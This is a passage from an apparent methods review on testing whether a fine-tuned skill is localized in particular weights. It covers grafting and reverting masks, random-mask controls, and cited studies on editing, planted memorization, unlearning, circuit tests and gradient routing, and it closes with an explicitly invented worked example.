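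Real results are rarely a clean yes or no, so it helps to express them as shares of what fine-tuning added. Let $s$ be the score on the task for the pretrained, fine-tuned, grafted and reverted models. Sufficiency and necessity are then

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{graft}} - s_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{pre}}}, \qquad N = \frac{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{revert}}}{s_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{pre}}}$$

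Reverting a mask is the same as grafting everything outside it, so $N$ equals 1 minus the sufficiency of the remaining changes. $S - N$ is therefore the amount by which the sum of the separate gains from the two parts of the update exceeds the whole gain. A positive value means the parts duplicate each other, and a negative value means they depend on each other. In the CLIP chart model, $S$ was 0.81 and $N$ was about 0 for the attention changes, which indicates heavy duplication. In the chain of two weights that both rose from 1 to 1.5, $S$ was 0.4 and $N$ was 0.6 for either weight, so the difference was −0.2.

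### Five tests and the figures to report

Researchers should report sufficiency ($S$) and necessity ($N$) on examples that they did not use to select the mask, using both accuracy and a continuous measure, such as the margin of the right answer. Even then, they should interpret a low $N$ cautiously, because later components can compensate for a reversion.

Specificity means that the changes matter to this skill and not to others. A test should measure how much performance on other skills drops after the reversion, including any skills the model gained in the same fine-tuning. Finding that one other skill survives is weak evidence of specificity, because almost any damage may impair a difficult skill before an easy one. A double dissociation is much stronger evidence. In neuropsychology, where the term comes from, this means that damage to one brain area impairs one ability and spares another,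 while damage to a different area does the reverse. For a fine-tuning update, a double dissociation requires two masks and two skills, and reverting the parameters in each mask should remove only the corresponding skill.

To test whether a mask is unique, we compare it with random masks and report the share that do equally well. Each random mask should select the same number of weights from each matrix as the original, and those weights should be similar in size and have moved by similar amounts. Otherwise the original mask may do better only because its weights moved more. If 100 random masks all do worse, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 97 percent of such masks would. But there are so many possible masks that the remaining 3 percent could include a vast number of good ones. The learned and Fisher grafts for RoBERTa's sentiment task both did far better than random grafts, yet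 had few weights in common. A claim of uniqueness therefore also requires a deliberate search for other masks that do equally well.

Transfer means that the result holds beyond the conditions in which the mask was found. We can keep the mask fixed and measure $S$ and $N$ again with new prompts, new answer formats and related tasks. To test a new seed, we apply the same mask to the update from another training run. The mask should produce a larger $S$ and $N$ in that run than random masks that select weights of similar magnitude. Counting the positions that changed in both runs is not enough, because small weights change visibly in most runs.

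### Why a successful edit says little about location

Researchers often support a claim of localization by editing the suspected location and showing that the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether localization correlates with editing success for facts such as which city the Space Needle is in.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" located facts with causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of the right answer recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. The paper then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix, to replace 652 facts with false ones, with edits at nine layers of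 GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

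The first of these figures calls for some caution because average success was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues edited except the last, so much of the variance probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Tracing also had little variation to predict at layers where nearly every edit succeeded. But they also tried three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move, and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the true answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

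"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." It does not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing measures which activations carry a fact, whereas editing measures where a change can override it, and an edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute. The experiments used short English statements of fact and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Even so, a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the layer stores the fact if an edit at almost any other layer would also have succeeded.

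In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed a case in which evidence that looks strong at first turns out not to support localization. An earlier method had made a model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch repeated this with Alpaca-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), so the chosen heads passed the usual control.

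However, the same activations determined both which heads to edit and which vectors to add, so a head that distinguished the answers poorly also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers and an objective related to DPO. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, and editing the random sets often worked just as well. The chosen heads' earlier advantage had come from how the method computed the edits.

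Wang and Veitch then trained edits at single heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five worked as well as unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection. If that share holds for the whole model, about 200 heads would work equally well. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the edit adds its vector through the chosen head, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a "single head" may therefore use information from the other heads in that layer.

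The originally chosen heads kept a small advantage in multiple-choice tests, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. These heads may have a special role in what the model represents but not in controlling its answers. Wang and Veitch argue that a strong claim of localization requires showing that a location is unique, or at least necessary. They allow weaker claims, but see no useful sense in which a behaviour can be localized to a location that works no better than a random one.

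Like masked training, a trained edit shows where a behaviour can be introduced, not where the existing model produces it. Grafting is a stricter test because it can use only the values that fine-tuning produced. Reverting is an even stricter test of a given model because it can only undo changes that fine-tuning made.

### Planting the answer in advance

We can judge localization methods better when we know the right location beforehand. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created such cases using sentences the models had not seen in training, which defined things that became prominent in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant. For each sentence, they picked 1 percent of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then ran several localization methods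 on the model and counted how many of the trained neurons each method found.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues used texts that the models had memorized in ordinary pretraining, so nobody knows where in the model they are stored. They switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. They argue that this tests location better than editing does, because switching neurons off leaves little freedom to produce the desired result in some other way. The table shows both experiments for Pythia 6.9B. Each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had trained in the planted test, and 0.5 percent of neurons in the other test.

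| Selection method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target text | Accuracy lost on other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly binary | 36.8% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Learned mask, graded | 39.9% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Size of activation | 7.9% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

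Every method did far better than chance. But in a test where the researchers had confined the memory to a known set of neurons, about 60 percent of the neurons selected by the best method were wrong. Beating a random control by a wide margin therefore doesn't show that most of the selected neurons are correct.

The ranking also depends on the test. The nearly binary mask removed the most of the target text, but the target lost only about four times as much as other texts did. Integrated gradients removed less of the target but was more specific, with a ratio between six and seven. The methods often failed to separate related texts. In GPT2-XL, for example, removing one postal address damaged others. This may be a failure of the methods, or the model may use the same neurons for similar texts, in which case no method could separate them completely.

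The planted locations are an imperfect standard, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Training may have changed some of the chosen weights without making them useful, and a method that correctly left those weights out would score lower. When they planted each sentence in only 0.1 percent of neurons, which leaves less room for changes that aren't useful, the nearly binary mask found 46.4 percent of those neurons, even though a random guess would find only a tenth as many as before.

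In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to individual weights. They divided 1,200 profiles from an existing dataset of fictional people into six groups. The profiles included email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. During further pretraining, text about each group could change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then applied standard unlearning methods, designed to make a model forget chosen information, to three of the groups.

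Each method's score was the probability that a planted weight showed more sign of being edited than a weight outside the planted set, with 0.5 being chance. For email addresses in the model with 1 billion weights, the best of three methods scored 0.515. Its edits had almost no connection with where training had put the addresses, yet it suppressed them almost as well as a reference method that could change only the planted weights.

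After the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details, fewer of the supposedly forgotten email addresses reappeared with the reference method than with the others, an advantage that a test of outputs would not detect. But for the numerical details, the best standard method resisted equally well. Boglioni and colleagues also explain that planting is needed because using one localization method to define the right answer for another shows only whether the two methods agree.

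The planted weights were chosen at random, so another 5 percent would presumably have worked too. A skill can therefore have a real location in one trained model even though training could have put it in many other places. For this reason, the uniqueness test compares masks on the same finished update and does not retrain the model.

### Formal tests and rival explanations

In research on circuits, some of these requirements have become statistical tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined three strict ones. Under equivalence, the circuit alone should be as likely to outperform the full model on an example as to do worse. Under independence, the scores of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Under minimality, removing any connection from the circuit should affect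 its performance. To judge whether that effect is large enough to count, they compare it with the effect of removing random connections that they had added to the circuit.

Two of the six circuits tested were built into small transformers by hand, and four were discovered in trained models. The built circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. These were the well-known circuit for choosing the right name and a circuit for comparing years. About 20 percent of the connections in the name circuit and about half of those in the year circuit could be removed with little effect.

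A circuit that fails a strict test can still be meaningful. In a more lenient test, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits are far from random but do not meet the ideal. A mask over an update could be tested the same way. Besides comparing it with random masks of equal size, we could enlarge the random masks until they perform as well as the chosen mask, and report how large they have to be.

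Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both tests assume that the circuit has the ideal property and reject this only if the data contradict it. A circuit that lacks the property can therefore pass if there are too few examples to reveal this. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

Even if an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

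Testing every subset of neurons is impossible in a large model but possible within a small group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons in language models with about 1 to 2 billion weights and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step made the models prefer the intermediate answer (France, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Random groups never had this effect.

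The full group was rarely necessary, and the smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. In the remaining 11 cases, every pair of successful subsets shared at least one neuron, but neurons outside the selected 12 might also have been able to change the answer.

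Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passes most of the usual tests for the wrong reason. In a smaller model that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin of the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing. The neurons produced nearly the same signal for every question, so they carried no detectable information about any particular city.

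A fine-tuning update could have a similar effect by, for instance, making the model more likely to answer in the expected format. One way to check is to replace the output that the selected changes add, $\Delta x$, with its average over unrelated problems. If the gain remains, the changes supply a constant signal rather than the solution to each problem. Good transfer is a reason to run this check, because a constant signal transfers very well.

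### Putting a skill in chosen weights

These difficulties arise when researchers look for a location after training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose the location beforehand. The network computes its output as usual, but during backpropagation a mask stops the gradients of certain examples from reaching anything outside the chosen region. If all examples of one skill can change only that region, the skill should develop there.

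In a simple demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They let images of 0 to 4 train only one half of the 32 numbers and images of 5 to 9 only the other, and added a penalty that favours small values. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all the digits using only the half trained on 5 to 9. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time. By contrast, when they simply trained the compressing network on only half of the digits, a decoder could still reconstruct the other half well from its output.

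The check is stronger than an ordinary ablation because the new decoder could learn to use whatever information was left. The equivalent check for a language model is to remove the region and then try to retrain the skill. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. They trained the model on some other articles with those weights set to zero, so that it learned to work without them.

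After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero and fine-tuned the model on biology again. It took 350 steps to match a model trained on everything. Models that had never seen the biology articles took 325 or 350 steps, depending on how strictly the researchers had filtered related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning method took only 50 steps. That model had kept most of its biology knowledge, while the model without its reserved weights had about as little as one never trained on the articles. The method also slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5 percent less computation would.

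Relearning speed is a further test of necessity for a fine-tuned skill. If a mask contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, the reverted model should relearn the skill no faster than the original pretrained model. Faster relearning would mean that the remaining changes still contain part of the skill, even if the model scored low after reverting.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several skills and to models of up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to each layer for every skill, alongside a larger shared block. They used one set of modules for each of four subjects, so they could test for dissociation across all four by switching on the modules for any one subject and measuring the effect on the rest.

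Each result is the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. In a model trained on children's stories, switching on the module for stories about aliens gave 0.99 on that subject and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. A separate model that had never seen the deadline stories scored 0.65, because general language ability helps with any story, so the 0.61 does not mean that removal failed. In a larger model, the method also separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and general abilities stayed close to normal.

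Both papers found that once labelled examples have established a region, similar unlabelled examples also tend to train it. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, switching off a module left performance on its subject at 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on data with only the labelled examples filtered out. Shilov and colleagues observed the likely reason in a smaller bilingual model, where text in the language to be removed produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than other text did.

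The researchers fixed the region in these models before the skill existed, so no search for a convenient combination of weights could have produced the result. Masks chosen after training rarely meet this standard. But the researchers trained the models from scratch and mostly measured how well they predicted text. Roland and colleagues do not know how later fine-tuning would affect the separation, and they expect the separation to fail for skills that overlap heavily. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) comes closer to fine-tuning because it starts from a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks called experts. The method freezes the shared weights and lets hazardous text train only certain removable experts. General text trains the other experts while the removable ones are off, so that the hazardous knowledge already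 in those other experts decays.

### A worked example with a 1 percent mask

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model both arithmetic word problems and translation into Welsh. Its arithmetic accuracy rises from 40 to 80 percent and its translation score from 30 to 70. A researcher learns a mask that selects 1 percent of the weights for arithmetic and wants to know whether the arithmetic skill is localized in those weights.

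The researcher fixes the mask and moves to 1,000 new problems. With that many problems, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a difference of one or two points may be chance. The researcher then grafts and reverts the mask, testing translation as well after the reversion, and repeats the procedure with 100 random masks matched as described above. The table gives five invented outcomes and the strongest claim each would support. In all five, reverting any of the random masks leaves arithmetic accuracy at 78 to 80 percent.

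| Arithmetic, mask grafted | Arithmetic, mask reverted | Arithmetic, random masks grafted | Translation, mask reverted | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 79 | 40–43 | 70 | These changes can give the pretrained model the skill, but the fine-tuned model does not need them. |
| 43 | 45 | 40–43 | 69 | The fine-tuned model needs these changes, but they work only together with others. |
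| 75 | 79 | 73–77 | 70 | One percent of the changes is enough, and it hardly matters which. |
| 78 | 44 | 40–43 | 35 | Both new skills depend on these changes. |
| 78 | 44 | 40–43 | 69 | In this model, these changes carry most of the gain in arithmetic, random sets like them do not, and translation hardly depends on them. |

Random grafts of 1 percent could reach 73 to 77 only if the researcher scaled up the remaining changes to compensate for the missing ones, as DARE does. The selected mask would then need the same scaling for a fair comparison.

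If reverting the masked weights to their pretrained values leaves the arithmetic score at 79, the changes to the other 99 percent of the weights are enough to supply the skill. A second search that excludes the first mask would then have a good chance of finding another mask that also supplies it. If reverting leaves the score at 44, all the remaining changes together add only 4 points to the pretrained model's score. A second mask that shares no weights with the first is then unlikely to exist, unless some of the remaining changes suppress the effect of others. Masks that partly overlap the first could still supply the skill. If repeated searches on different problems always return the same few weights, those weights are a better candidate for the skill's location than any single mask.

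The last outcome in the table is the strongest support for localization, and further tests can show how far the claim extends. The researcher could learn a mask for translation and revert that one instead. If translation falls to 33 and arithmetic stays at 79, the result is a double dissociation, and the researcher can claim that the update keeps the two skills largely separate. If reverting the arithmetic mask has no effect on problems written as equations, the claim has to be limited to word problems. If reverting the same mask in the update from another seed has no more effect than reverting random ones, the location is specific to this training run and doesn't apply to the skill in general.

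Even if every test succeeds, the results support a claim only about where the gain from fine-tuning is located, not that the model does arithmetic in these weights. The grafted changes work only inside the pretrained network, so they could be a small wrapper, like the one that turned a count of a's into a count of b's, that produces the same scores while the pretrained weights do the arithmetic. To rule that out, the researcher would have to trace the computation and find the arithmetic steps in the parts of the network that the mask changes.
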